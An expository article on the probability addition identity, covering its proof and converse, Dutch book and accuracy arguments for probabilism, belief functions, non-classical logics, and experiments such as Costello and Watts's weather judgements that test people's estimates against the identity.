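# Do probability judgements add up? Testing estimates against P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

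## The identity and why every probability measure obeys it

The addition identity is a rule of probability theory. It ties together the probabilities of two events, the probability that both happen, and the probability that at least one does:

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

The identity is the two-event case of the inclusion–exclusion principle. Psychologists use it to examine human judgement by asking someone how likely A is, how likely B is, how likely both are, and how likely it is that at least one will happen. The addition score is the sum of the estimates for A and for B, minus the sum of the estimates for "A and B" and "A or B". It is zero when the four answers satisfy the identity.

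Since the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and many after them, have argued that people judge probabilities by rules of thumb that lead to systematic errors. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) argues instead that people follow probability theory but make random errors, and it offers estimates that satisfy the identity as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how much the identity rules out.

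Suppose that of 100 days in a weather record, 60 were cloudy, 50 were cold and 30 were both. Then 30 days were cloudy but not cold and 20 were cold but not cloudy, so 80 days were at least one of the two. The two sides of the identity match, since 60 + 50 = 110 and 30 + 80 = 110. A cloudy, cold day is counted twice on the left, once as cloudy and once as cold, and twice on the right, once under "both" and once under "at least one". A day with only one of the two properties is counted once on each side, and a clear, mild day is not counted on either. Each day adds the same amount to both sides, so the totals match for any weather record. Dividing everything by 100 turns the counts into proportions, 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.3 + 0.8.

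### Events, "or" and the axioms

Probabilities are not always proportions of a finished record, so the general claim needs a general definition. The standard one comes from Kolmogorov (1950), *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, first published in German in 1933. Kolmogorov treats an event as a subset of the set of all possible outcomes. If somebody tosses a coin twice, the outcomes are HH, HT, TH and TT, and the event "both tosses come up the same" is the set containing HH and TT. "A and B" is the set of outcomes that belong to both events, and "A or B" is the set of outcomes that belong to at least one. Events with no outcome in common are exclusive. The impossible event is the empty set, and the certain event is the set of all outcomes.

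A probability measure is a function P that gives every event a number and satisfies these axioms:

- P(A) is never negative.
- The certain event has probability 1.
- If A and B are exclusive, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The proof of the identity relies almost entirely on the last axiom, additivity. Kolmogorov motivates this axiom by counting. If two mutually exclusive events happen m₁ and m₂ times in n repetitions of an experiment, then one or the other happens m₁ + m₂ times, so their fractions add too. The axioms also imply that the impossible event has probability zero, because the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1, and the opposite of the impossible event is the certain event, which has probability 1.

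Kolmogorov also requires countable additivity, which extends the rule to infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that this extension is controversial, but the addition identity does not depend on it.

The "or" in the identity is inclusive, so it covers the case where both events happen. In everyday English, "or" is often exclusive. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, give the example of a child who may have one dessert or another but not both. With the exclusive reading, the weather sums no longer match, since only 50 of the 100 days were cloudy or cold but not both, and 30 + 50 is 80 rather than 110. The difference is the 30 days that were both. A person who read "or" this way and reasoned perfectly would therefore have an addition score equal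 to P(A and B), not zero.

Unlike coin tosses and recorded weather, many of the events that people judge have no frequencies to draw on. Their probabilities are usually read as subjective, meaning that each number measures a person's degree of belief that a statement is true. Additivity makes sense for degrees of belief too. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, give the example of the man in the next seat on a plane. The probability that he is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed, even though this man on this flight is not a repeatable experiment.

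Degrees of belief are assigned to sentences rather than sets. Negri (2013), in *Partial Probability and Kleene Logic*, translates between the two by replacing each sentence with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so that "and" between sentences becomes the overlap of two sets. Any theorem about probability measures then holds for degrees of belief that satisfy the axioms. Philosophers disagree about why a person's beliefs ought to satisfy them.

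### The proof and its converse

Two overlapping events cut "A or B" into three exclusive parts. Write x for the probability of "A and not B", y for the probability of "A and B", and z for the probability of "B and not A". By additivity,

P(A) = x + y,

P(B) = y + z,

P(A or B) = x + y + z.

Adding the first two lines gives x + 2y + z. Adding y, which is P(A and B), to the third line gives the same sum, so the identity holds. The line for P(A), written out in full, is P(A and B) + P(A and not B) = P(A). This is the expansion identity, and psychologists can test people's estimates against it separately.

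Moving terms around gives a version that will matter below:

P(A or B) − P(B) = P(A) − P(A and B).

Both sides are equal to x, the probability that A happens without B.

Conversely, any function f that satisfies the identity for every pair of events and gives the impossible event the value zero is additive. If A and B are exclusive, "A and B" is the impossible event, so f(A and B) = 0 and the identity becomes f(A) + f(B) = f(A or B), which is additivity. *Finitely Additive, Modular and Probability Functions on Pre-semirings* (2016) states the equivalence for any Boolean algebra, meaning any system of events closed under "and", "or" and "not".

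The condition about the impossible event cannot be dropped. A judge who answers 0.5 to every question always satisfies the identity, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5, but also gives 0.5 to things that cannot happen. More generally, the identity still holds if all the values of a probability measure are multiplied by one factor and increased by one constant, because both sides change by the same amount, so four estimates can each be biased and still satisfy the identity.

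Additivity and the identity are nearly interchangeable, so some logicians put the identity among the axioms. Weatherson (2003), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, wanted axioms that would make sense for non-classical logics. In intuitionistic logic "A or not A" is not automatically true, so we can't assume that B splits into "B and A" and "B and not A", and the proof above fails at that step. Taking the identity as an axiom avoids the problem.

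Doty (2026), in *Suppes' Theorem For Probability Logic*, gives a computer-checked proof that the two approaches agree for classical logic. Doty credits the alternative list of axioms to Brian Gaines and, independently, to Weatherson. Its four axioms are that a logical truth gets probability 1, a contradiction gets 0, the identity holds, and a statement is never more probable than a statement that follows from it. The last axiom, monotonicity, is needed because it does not follow from the identity.

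### Dependent events, and more than two

Nothing in the proof concerned how A and B influence each other. Two events are independent when P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), so that learning of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Kolmogorov defines independence only after the axioms and their first consequences are in place. The weather example happens to describe independent events, as 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and a reader might suspect that the sums rely on this. They do not. Keep 60 cloudy days and 50 cold ones, and vary the number of days that were both:

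| Cloudy and cold | Cloudy or cold | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 110 |
| 30 | 80 | 110 |
| 45 | 65 | 110 |
| 50 | 60 | 110 |

If the numbers of cloudy days and cold days are fixed, each extra day that is both cloudy and cold leaves one fewer day that is at least one of the two. The identity therefore holds however the events are related, so an experimenter can test it with any pair of events without knowing what connection people see between them. To test whether people multiply P(A) by P(B), the experimenter would have to know whether they regard the events as independent.

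For three events the corresponding formula is

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C).

The three-event identity follows from applying the two-event identity to "A or B" and C, then applying it again to their overlap, "A and C, or B and C". If 40 of the 100 days were also windy, with 25 cloudy and windy, 20 cold and windy, and 15 all three, then the number of days with at least one of the properties is 60 + 50 + 40 − 30 − 25 − 20 + 15 = 90. The pattern continues for any number of events, with the signs alternating. Testing it quickly becomes laborious, though, because three events already require eight estimates instead of four.

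### Numbers that balance and still cannot be probabilities

Estimates are coherent if a single probability measure could have produced them. Carlson and Yates stress the distinction between coherence and accuracy. For example, someone who put the chance of a cloudy day at 0.1, a cold day at 0.1, both at 0.05 and at least one at 0.15 would have coherent estimates that are badly wrong about the 100 days above.

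Balance is necessary for coherence, but it is not sufficient. P(A and B) must also lie within limits:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The upper limit on P(A and B) holds because every outcome in "A and B" is also in A and in B. The lower limit follows from the identity. Since P(A or B) cannot exceed 1, P(A and B) cannot be less than P(A) + P(B) − 1. Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*, give the example of two events with probability 0.6 each. An estimate of 0.1 for P(A and B) is too low, because the events must overlap by at least 0.2, and 0.7 is too high.

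People commit the conjunction fallacy when they exceed the upper limit by rating "A and B" as more probable than A or than B alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's famous example, Linda is a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of activism, and many people rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". More than 80% of participants did so in some versions, although Costello and Watts point out that the rate falls to between 10% and 50% in experiments designed to exclude misunderstandings of the wording.

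People commit the disjunction fallacy when they rate "A or B" as less probable than A alone or B alone. Carlson and Yates had 101 people rank events such as a rise in car prices, a good season for the Detroit Tigers, both, and either. On each of the two problems, more than half of them ranked the "or" statement below at least one of its parts. In a second study, with 174 students, the error rate was over 80%. Some of those students saw the wording "A or B, or both", which made no detectable difference, so an exclusive reading of "or" does not explain the errors well.

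Bar-Hillel and Neter (1992), in *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It*, observe that the two fallacies are formally the same mistake, since in each a person rates an event as more probable than another event that includes it. This violates the monotonicity axiom.

A judge who gives 0.3 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.4 for "A and B" and 0.7 for "A or B" has an addition score of exactly zero, because 0.3 + 0.8 and 0.4 + 0.7 both equal 1.1. Yet 0.4 is more than 0.3, which is a conjunction fallacy, and 0.7 is less than 0.8, which is a disjunction fallacy. No probability measure fits these numbers, because it would have to give "A and not B" a probability of 0.3 − 0.4, or −0.1. A judge can arrive at these figures by forming both compound estimates as weighted averages of 0.3 and 0.8.

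The two errors in the example are the same size because the identity can be rearranged as P(A or B) − P(B) = P(A) − P(A and B). A judge whose four estimates satisfy the identity exactly can therefore rate "A and B" above A only by rating "A or B" below B by the same amount, and vice versa.

Four balanced estimates are coherent if none of the parts they imply ("A and B", "A and not B", "B and not A", and neither) is negative. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the estimate for "A and B" cannot be negative and the estimate for "A or B" cannot exceed 100%, so the first and last parts cannot be negative. The other two are not negative as long as the estimate for "A and B" is no higher than either the estimate for A or the estimate for B. Balanced answers on such a scale are therefore incoherent only when they contain the paired fallacies.

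A judge can also violate the identity without committing either fallacy, so checking only for the fallacies would miss the error. For example, estimates of 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.3 for "A and B" and 0.9 for "A or B" contain neither fallacy, but P(A) + P(B) is 1.1 and P(A and B) + P(A or B) is 1.2.

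## Why degrees of belief are expected to obey the identity, and who disagrees

Suppose a judge gives 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.4 for "A and B" and 0.9 for "A or B". The addition score is 1.1 − 1.3, or −0.20, so no probability measure fits these estimates. This alone doesn't show that the judge is irrational, because Kolmogorov's axioms define probability measures and are not rules about what to believe. Probabilism, the view that a rational person's degrees of belief satisfy the axioms, needs a separate argument. Philosophers have mostly relied on two, one about the bets the judge would accept and one about how far the judge's estimates are from the truth.

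### The betting argument

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the betting argument traces to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing in a 1926 essay. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. Both linked degrees of belief to fair prices for bets. If a bet pays $1 when a statement is true and nothing when it is false, someone who believes the statement to degree 0.6 should regard 60 cents as a fair price and be as willing to sell the bet for that as to buy it.

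A cunning bettor who knows the judge's four numbers, and nothing else about A and B, can now make a certain profit. The bettor sells the judge a bet on "A and B" for 40 cents and a bet on "A or B" for 90 cents. The bettor also buys from the judge a bet on A for 60 cents and a bet on B for 50 cents. The judge has paid $1.30 and received $1.10, and so starts 20 cents down. Then the bets come due:

| Outcome | Judge collects | Judge pays out | Judge's overall result |
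|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | $2 | $2 | −$0.20 |
| Only A true | $1 | $1 | −$0.20 |
| Only B true | $1 | $1 | −$0.20 |
| Neither true | $0 | $0 | −$0.20 |

The payments cancel because, as with the cloudy and cold days, the number of true simple statements equals the number of true compound statements in every outcome. The certain loss per dollar staked equals the size of the addition score. If the score were positive, the bettor would take the other side of all four bets.

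A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955 that nobody can make one against prices that satisfy all the axioms. Prices that satisfy only the identity can still be open to a Dutch book. The judge in the previous section who gave 0.3, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 would break even on the four bets above, but would also buy a bet on "A and B" for 40 cents and sell a bet on A for 30 cents. The judge would then lose 10 cents if A is false or if A and B are both true, and $1.10 if only A is true.

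One objection is that the judge can refuse to bet, or may never meet such a bettor. A bettor could even reverse the four bets and give the judge a certain gain of 20 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek turned this into a parody, the "Czech book" argument, whose conclusion is that people ought to violate the axioms. Hájek answers the parody by supposing that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent people can then make certain gains too, for instance by paying 45 cents each for a bet on heads and a bet on tails, so only certain losses are unique to incoherent people.

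Many philosophers treat the bets as a way of exposing an inconsistency in the beliefs, since it would be odd if the beliefs were faulty only because a swindler might exploit them. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". In the example, a bet on A together with a bet on B pays exactly what the two compound bets pay, whatever happens, yet the judge values the first pair at $1.10 and the second at $1.30. The philosopher Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind" inconsistency. Not every violation of the axioms involves this kind of inconsistency. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything values both pairs at $1.00 but is still incoherent.

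Critics have attacked the step of adding 60 cents and 50 cents to get a valuation of $1.10. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) makes this step an explicit premise, the Package Principle, under which someone who ought to pay one price for a bet and another price for a second bet ought to pay the sum for both. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, finds the objection in work by Henry Kyburg and, more prominently, in Frederic Schick's *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a man who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse to take both, since losing both would leave him without bus fare.

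Small stakes remove the worry about the bus fare, but the objection also applies when the money doesn't matter. Schwarz (2018), in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, asks why an incoherent person who cares about the net result of all their transactions should make every one of them. Suppose the judge has already bought the two compound bets and sold the bet on A. The judge has spent 70 cents overall, and the three bets together will bring in $1 if B is true and nothing otherwise, which is the same as having bought a bet on B for 70 cents. Selling a bet on B for 50 cents would now guarantee a 20-cent loss, and the judge can see this and decline.

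Declining at that point does not help much, because the three bets cost 70 cents and the judge's own estimate of 0.5 for B makes them worth only 50. To avoid this, the judge has to turn down an earlier bet, even though it looks fair by itself, because of how it combines with the others.

A judge can do this systematically. Alexander Pruss describes a non-probabilist who values bets with a "level set integral" and so avoids all Dutch books, if the estimates satisfy some weaker axioms. For bets that cost nothing after purchase, the rule adds up the judge's confidence that the payoff will reach each level. A bet on A and a bet on B together pay at least $1 if "A or B" is true and $2 if "A and B" is true. The judge therefore values the pair at 0.9 + 0.4, or $1.30, which is also the value of the two compound bets. Ramsey's complaint still partly applies to such a judge, who values the two bets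 at $1.10 in separate transactions and $1.30 in one.

In defence of the Package Principle, Armendt suggests that values generally add up closely enough for the argument's purposes. The philosopher David Christensen instead restricts the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value each extra dollar equally. Incoherent beliefs sanction bets that guarantee these agents a loss, and Christensen infers that the same beliefs would be defective in anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably rejects that inference, because the loss depends on the simple agent's preferences as well as their beliefs.

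The betting argument also assumes that a judge's estimate for a statement is the fair price of a bet on it. Suppose a judge gives 0.6 to A and 0.6 to "not A", and is offered a bet that pays $1 if A is true. If the judge weighs the possible gain by the first number and the possible loss by the second, the two balance at a price of 50 cents, so 60 cents is too much. Estimates equal fair prices only if the estimates for a statement and its opposite already sum to 1, which is part of what probabilism is supposed to establish. Wroński and Godziszewski, in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, build on this point to define a class of people who violate the axioms but, they argue, are immune to the classical betting argument.

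### The accuracy argument

The accuracy argument is based on the error in a judge's estimates rather than on bets. A true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and the error for each statement is the squared difference between that value and the judge's estimate. The sum of these squares is the Brier score, a standard measure of error for forecasts.

Moving each of the judge's four numbers by 0.05 in the direction that reduces the imbalance gives 0.65 for A, 0.55 for B, 0.35 for "A and B" and 0.85 for "A or B". Both sides of the identity now equal 1.20, and the new numbers are coherent. The table lists the squared errors in the order A, B, "A and B", "A or B".

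| Outcome | Errors of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 | Total | Errors of 0.65, 0.55, 0.35, 0.85 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.1225 + 0.2025 + 0.4225 + 0.0225 | 0.77 |
| Only A true | 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.1225 + 0.3025 + 0.1225 + 0.0225 | 0.57 |
| Only B true | 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.4225 + 0.2025 + 0.1225 + 0.0225 | 0.77 |
| Neither true | 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.81 | 1.58 | 0.4225 + 0.3025 + 0.1225 + 0.7225 | 1.57 |

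In every outcome, the adjusted numbers have a total error 0.01 smaller than the original numbers do. So the judge can know, without learning anything about A or B, that the adjusted numbers are closer to the truth.

The improvement is the same each time because truth values also satisfy the addition identity. Moving an estimate e by δ changes its squared error by 2δ(e − v) + δ², where v is the truth value. The four δ² terms add up to 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01. In the other terms the v's cancel, because v for A plus v for B always equals v for "A and B" plus v for "A or B". Those terms add up to 2 × 0.05 × (−0.20) = −0.02, so the total change is −0.01. In general, for an addition score s, the same kind of shift moves each estimate by a quarter of s and reduces the total squared error by s²/4.

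The general theorem covers all violations of the axioms, whether or not they show up in the addition score. For every incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set is more accurate in every outcome, and this is not true of any coherent set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) credits the theorem to de Finetti, Leonard Savage, Joel Predd and colleagues (2009), and others. De Finetti worked out the mathematics for squared error, and James Joyce turned the result into a philosophical argument in 1998. Joyce holds that accuracy makes degrees of belief good or bad as beliefs, so it is irrational to hold estimates that are certain to be less accurate than some others.

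The argument from accuracy depends on how error is measured. If error is the plain distance between estimate and truth, without squaring, the judge's original totals in the four outcomes are 1.6, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.4, and the adjusted totals are the same. No other set of four numbers has a lower total error than the original in every outcome, because any change that lowers the total when both statements are true raises it by the same amount when neither is. A judge who measures error this way therefore has no accuracy-based reason to change the estimates.

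Defenders answer that plain distance is a bad measure. Someone who is 70% sure of rain and wants to minimise the expected distance should announce 100%, since the expected distance is 0.42 for an estimate of 0.7 and 0.30 for an estimate of 1. With squared error, 0.7 is the best estimate, with an expected error of 0.21 against 0.30 for an estimate of 1. A measure is strictly proper if anyone with coherent estimates minimises their expected error only by announcing exactly those estimates. The general theorem applies to continuous, strictly proper measures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, philosophers now most commonly assume such measures in these arguments.

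Joyce (2009) defended the restriction to strictly proper measures by arguing that each coherent set of estimates is the uniquely rational response to some possible evidence. If a measure made one of these sets look no better than an alternative, a person could abandon that set without new evidence. Hájek has criticised this defence, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has replied. A sceptic can fairly object that the defence favours coherent estimates from the outset, although it does not presuppose that incoherent ones are irrational.

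Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raise a different problem, about evidence. In their example, someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and gives 0.7 to heads and 0.6 to tails. Many other pairs of estimates have a lower squared error whichever way the coin lands, but all of them change the 0.7, the one number the person had good grounds for.

The same thing happens with A and B. Suppose the judge knows from a long record that the chance of A is 0.6. Any set of numbers that beats the judge's in all four outcomes has to change that 0.6, because the other three estimates are coherent on their own and fit a probability measure that gives A 0.8. The sensible repair is to keep 0.6 and spread the correction over the other three, which gives about 0.567 for B, 0.333 for "A and B" and 0.833 for "A or B". These numbers do 0.04 worse than the originals if A is true and about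 0.093 better if A is false. At the known chance of 0.6, they do about 0.013 better on average, whether or not B is true. So coherent estimates are still more accurate on average in this case, but the comparison has to use known chances as well as possible outcomes. Pettigrew has used the same kind of comparison to argue that degrees of belief should follow known chances.

The argument also fails when a person's estimates influence the events. The encyclopedia describes a mind-reader who makes a statement true if a person holds one particular incoherent pair of estimates for the statement and its negation, and otherwise arranges things so that the person's estimates are inaccurate. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the incoherent pair is the only rational choice in that case. The problem does not affect ordinary judgements about the weather, because the weather does not depend on what anyone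 expects.

### Cox's theorem

Richard Cox, an American physicist, gave a third argument in 1946. He assumed that confidence in a statement, given some information, is a real number, and that equivalent statements get the same number. He also assumed that confidence in "A and B" depends only on confidence in B and on confidence in A given B, and that confidence in "not A" depends only on confidence in A. If these dependences meet some further conditions, the numbers can be rescaled to obey the product rule, P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B), and the rule P(not A) = 1 − P(A).

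The addition identity follows from these two rules, because "A or B" is false exactly when A and B are both false:

P(A or B) = 1 − P(not A) × P(not B given not A)

= 1 − P(not A) × (1 − P(B given not A))

= P(A) + P(B and not A)

= P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that Cox's original postulates were not sufficient, and later versions of the theorem add assumptions to fix this. Because the theorem allows rescaling, a judge's numbers can also meet the postulates without obeying the identity. For example, the squares of the weather probabilities, 0.36, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.64, meet Cox's postulates but have an addition score of −0.12.

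### Belief functions

Glenn Shafer, an American statistician, rejects the idea that confidence in A fixes confidence in "not A". In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), building on work by Arthur Dempster, Shafer proposed measuring belief in a statement by the weight of the evidence for it. Someone with no evidence for or against A should then give both A and "not A" zero.

Suppose a guard knows only that either Anna or Bert, but not both, took a key. Shafer's method divides a total weight of 1 among sets of possibilities, according to what the evidence establishes. Belief in a statement is the total weight on sets in which the statement is true of every possibility. All the weight goes on the set containing Anna and Bert, because the evidence doesn't narrow it down further. "Anna or Bert took it" is true of both possibilities, so it gets 1. "Anna took it" and "Bert took it" are each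 true of only one, so each gets 0. "Both took it" is true of neither and also gets 0. The addition score is 0 + 0 − 0 − 1 = −1.

This lets Shafer distinguish ignorance from evenly balanced evidence. If the guard had watched Anna and Bert toss a fair coin to decide who would take the key, Shafer would have the guard give 0.5 to each. A probabilist has to divide a total of 1 between Anna and Bert whether or not there was a coin toss, and will probably answer 0.5 and 0.5 either way. Without the coin toss, an even split is also hard to justify. If the suspects were Anna and three brothers from another family, splitting evenly between the two families would give Anna one half, but splitting evenly between the four people would give her one quarter.

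Belief functions do obey a weaker rule, in which belief in "A or B" is at least as high as the identity requires. Evidence that establishes A, or B, or both adds the same weight to both sides of the identity, while evidence that establishes only that at least one of them is true adds weight only to "A or B". The addition score is therefore never positive, and its size is the weight of the evidence that supports "A or B" without supporting either in particular.

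The judge's estimates of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 form a valid belief function. It gives a weight of 0.4 to evidence that both A and B are true, 0.2 to evidence for A that leaves B open, 0.1 to evidence for B that leaves A open, 0.2 to evidence that at least one is true, and the last 0.1 to no conclusion at all. The estimate for A is then 0.4 + 0.2, the estimate for B is 0.4 + 0.1, and the estimate for "A or B" is the sum of all the weights except the last 0.1. The 20 cents that the judge lost to the bettor corresponds to the 0.2 of evidence that at least one is true but doesn't show which.

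Shafer still has to answer the betting and accuracy arguments. Weatherson notes that in 1981 Shafer gave reasons for separating belief from decisions, which would answer the betting argument but not arguments that don't rely on decisions. The guard's numbers do badly on accuracy. Their squared error is 1 whoever took the key, and giving 0.5 to Anna and 0.5 to Bert would halve it.

One answer depends on what the numbers are supposed to be close to. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, discusses supervaluationism, a theory of vague language in which a statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. If a colour swatch called Patchy is on the border between red and orange, "Patchy is red or not red" is true, but neither "Patchy is red" nor "Patchy is not red" is. If an all-knowing person would give 1 to true statements and 0 to all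 others, the rational degrees of belief are exactly Shafer's belief functions, by a theorem of Jeff Paris that draws on work by Shafer and Jean-Yves Jaffray. Applied to the guard, this would mean comparing each number with 1 if the evidence proves the statement and 0 if it doesn't, and by that standard the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 1 have no error. But a guard who gives these numbers is reporting what the evidence proves, not how likely it is that Anna took the key.

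### Logics in which "A or not A" can fail

Like Shafer, other critics of probabilism want to allow low numbers for both A and "not A", but they keep the addition identity and change the logic instead. In strong Kleene logic, a statement can be true, neither true nor false, or false, ranked from best to worst in that order. "A or B" takes the better status of its two parts, and "A and B" takes the worse. If Patchy is a borderline case of red, "Patchy is red or not red" is neither true nor false.

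Suppose somebody is 30% sure that Patchy is red and 70% sure that it is borderline, and gives credit only for truth. They give 0.3 to "red", 0 to "not red", 0.3 to "red or not red" and 0 to "red and not red". The estimates for "red" and "not red" sum to only 0.3, but the identity still holds, since 0.3 + 0 = 0 + 0.3. It holds for any pair of statements in this logic, because "A or B" takes the better of the two statements' values and "A and B" takes the worse, so the sum is unchanged.

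Williams gives the general condition. If a person's degrees of belief are averages of truth values, weighted by how likely the person finds each possibility, they satisfy the identity whenever the truth values do. Supervaluationist truth values can violate the identity, since "red or not red" can have the value 1 when "red" and "not red" both have 0. Many other logics meet the condition, including the Logic of Paradox, in which some statements, such as "this sentence is not true", are both true and false. Someone could satisfy the identity by giving degree of belief 1 to that sentence, its negation, their conjunction and their disjunction.

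In fuzzy logics, truth comes in degrees, and "and" and "or" have several rival definitions. Milne (2009), in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many valued Propositions*, lists the Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logics among those that satisfy the identity. In product logic, for example, if two statements are true to degrees a and b, their conjunction is true to degree ab and their disjunction to degree a + b − ab. These degrees sum to a + b.

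The betting and accuracy arguments for probabilism both still work when the logic changes. *A note on the Dutch Book method* (Paris, 2001) extended the betting argument to modal, intuitionistic and paraconsistent logics, the last of which tolerate contradictions. It also showed that, for a wide range of logics, degrees of belief satisfy the four axioms in Doty's proof (which include the addition identity) exactly when nobody can exploit them. What counts as a logical truth, a contradiction or a consequence then depends on the logic. Williams showed that accuracy arguments lead to the same four axioms for strong Kleene logic when inaccuracy is measured by squared error.

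Weatherson reaches the identity through bets in intuitionistic logic, where a statement counts as established only once there is a proof or its equivalent. Real bets work somewhat like this, because the winner collects only when the truth comes out. In Weatherson's example, someone might pay 40 cents for a bet that a particular man committed a murder and 30 cents for a bet that he did not, where each bet pays a dollar if it wins. The prices total 70 cents, not the dollar that the classical axioms require, because neither bet pays if nobody ever finds out. A bet on "he did it or he did not" pays only when one of the separate bets does, so 70 cents is the right price for it too. The two packages of bets from the first table therefore still pay the same in every situation, and a person who prices them differently is still inconsistent.

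Weatherson recommends this position to people who would otherwise follow Shafer, because it lets them give low numbers to both a statement and its opposite without giving up addition. It also gives them a principled objection to the standard arguments for probabilism, all of which rely on classical logic. The drawback is that, on Weatherson's account, a bet on "Anna or Bert took the key" pays only when it becomes known which of them did. If the guard expects never to find out, the estimate for "Anna or Bert" has to be close to 0, although the guard is certain that "neither of them took it" is false. On Shafer's account, the guard gives "Anna or Bert" a 1, which breaks the identity.

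## How elicited estimates are tested against the identity

At about the time Kemeny and Lehman proved their theorem about Dutch books, Cohen, Dearnaley and Hansel (1956) studied how people's estimates of success and failure add up, in *The addition of subjective probabilities*. In *Subjective probabilities for unions of events*, Beach and Peterson (1966) had people estimate the probabilities of events and of their unions ("A or B") in three tasks. The estimates for the unions roughly equalled the sums of those for the separate events. Probability theory requires this only for exclusive events, where P(A and B) is zero, so the result supports additivity but doesn't test the identity for events that can occur together.

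Results differed in later studies on how often people rate "A or B" as less likely than one of its parts. Carlson and Yates list two studies in which people often did so, one of them by the psychologist Robert Wyer in 1976, and three in which people rarely did, including Beach and Peterson's.

Wyer also studied judgements of P(A and B), in an experiment described by Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*. Participants read that people rarely have one attribute and usually have another. They then estimated the probability that someone has each attribute and the probability that someone has both. Wyer multiplied the first two estimates and compared the product with the third. The estimates for "both" rose and fell closely with the products but were consistently higher. The higher estimates are errors only if participants regarded the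 attributes as independent.

*On the subjective probability of compound events*, a 1973 paper, reports that people's estimates for compound events are biased towards the probabilities of the components, so they overestimate "and" and underestimate "or". These two errors can cancel in the addition score even when neither is large enough to be a fallacy. Of the 100 days in the weather records, a judge might estimate that 60 were cloudy, 50 were cold, 40 were both and 70 were at least one. The estimate for "both" is 10 too high and the estimate for "at least one" is 10 too low, so the score is zero.

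A test of the identity needs estimates of all four probabilities for the same pair of events. Carlson and Yates presented all four events together, but they asked for rankings, and ranks can't be added.

The four numbers from which Costello and Watts first calculated addition scores came from an experiment that Costello had run for another purpose. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer had argued that the rules of probability apply only to repeatable events, so judgements about a single case such as Linda can't break them. Costello asked about the weather, which is repeatable, and people still committed both fallacies.

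### Asking for the four numbers

Costello made 12 pairs by combining each of four kinds of weather (cloudy, windy, sunny and thundery) with each of three others (cold, frosty and sleety). Both lists mix likely and unlikely events. The mix matters because people tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, with little distortion near 50%. If every event had a probability near 50%, there would be hardly any bias to cancel.

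In a second experiment, Costello and Watts chose pairs of events that were related in different ways. For example, rain is more likely on a cloudy day and cold is less likely on a sunny one, but the identity applies to both pairs. The choice of events does affect how often people commit the conjunction fallacy. According to Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, its rate is very low for some events and 80% or more for others.

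In the first experiment, 42 people were asked for the probability that the weather would be, say, cloudy and cold on a random day in Ireland. Another 41 were asked to imagine 100 random days and say how many would be cloudy and cold. Earlier research had found that people commit fewer fallacies when they estimate frequencies. Here the fallacy rates hardly differed, and Costello and Watts combined the two groups. Comparing the groups' addition scores would have been a better check on whether they could be combined, because estimates can violate the identity without containing a fallacy.

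Each person answered 31 questions on a web page, one for each of the seven simple events and two for each pair, using whole numbers from 0 to 100. The questions came in random order. If the four about a pair had always come together, people could have worked out the last answer from the other three. People seem to use their earlier answers to some extent, since *Naive Probability* (2014) found that they estimate compound events faster when they have already estimated the components. Random order spreads this influence across the questions but can't remove it, because "cold" alone appears in 9 of the 31. The order may also change the estimates themselves, an effect that quantum models are meant to explain.

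The ends of the scale can bias the addition score. Someone who thinks a day is almost never both sunny and sleety can make a large error upwards but not downwards. Such errors raise the estimates for "A and B" and lower the score. Errors near 100 on "A or B" questions lower those estimates and raise the score, but they will be less common if most of the events are unlikely.

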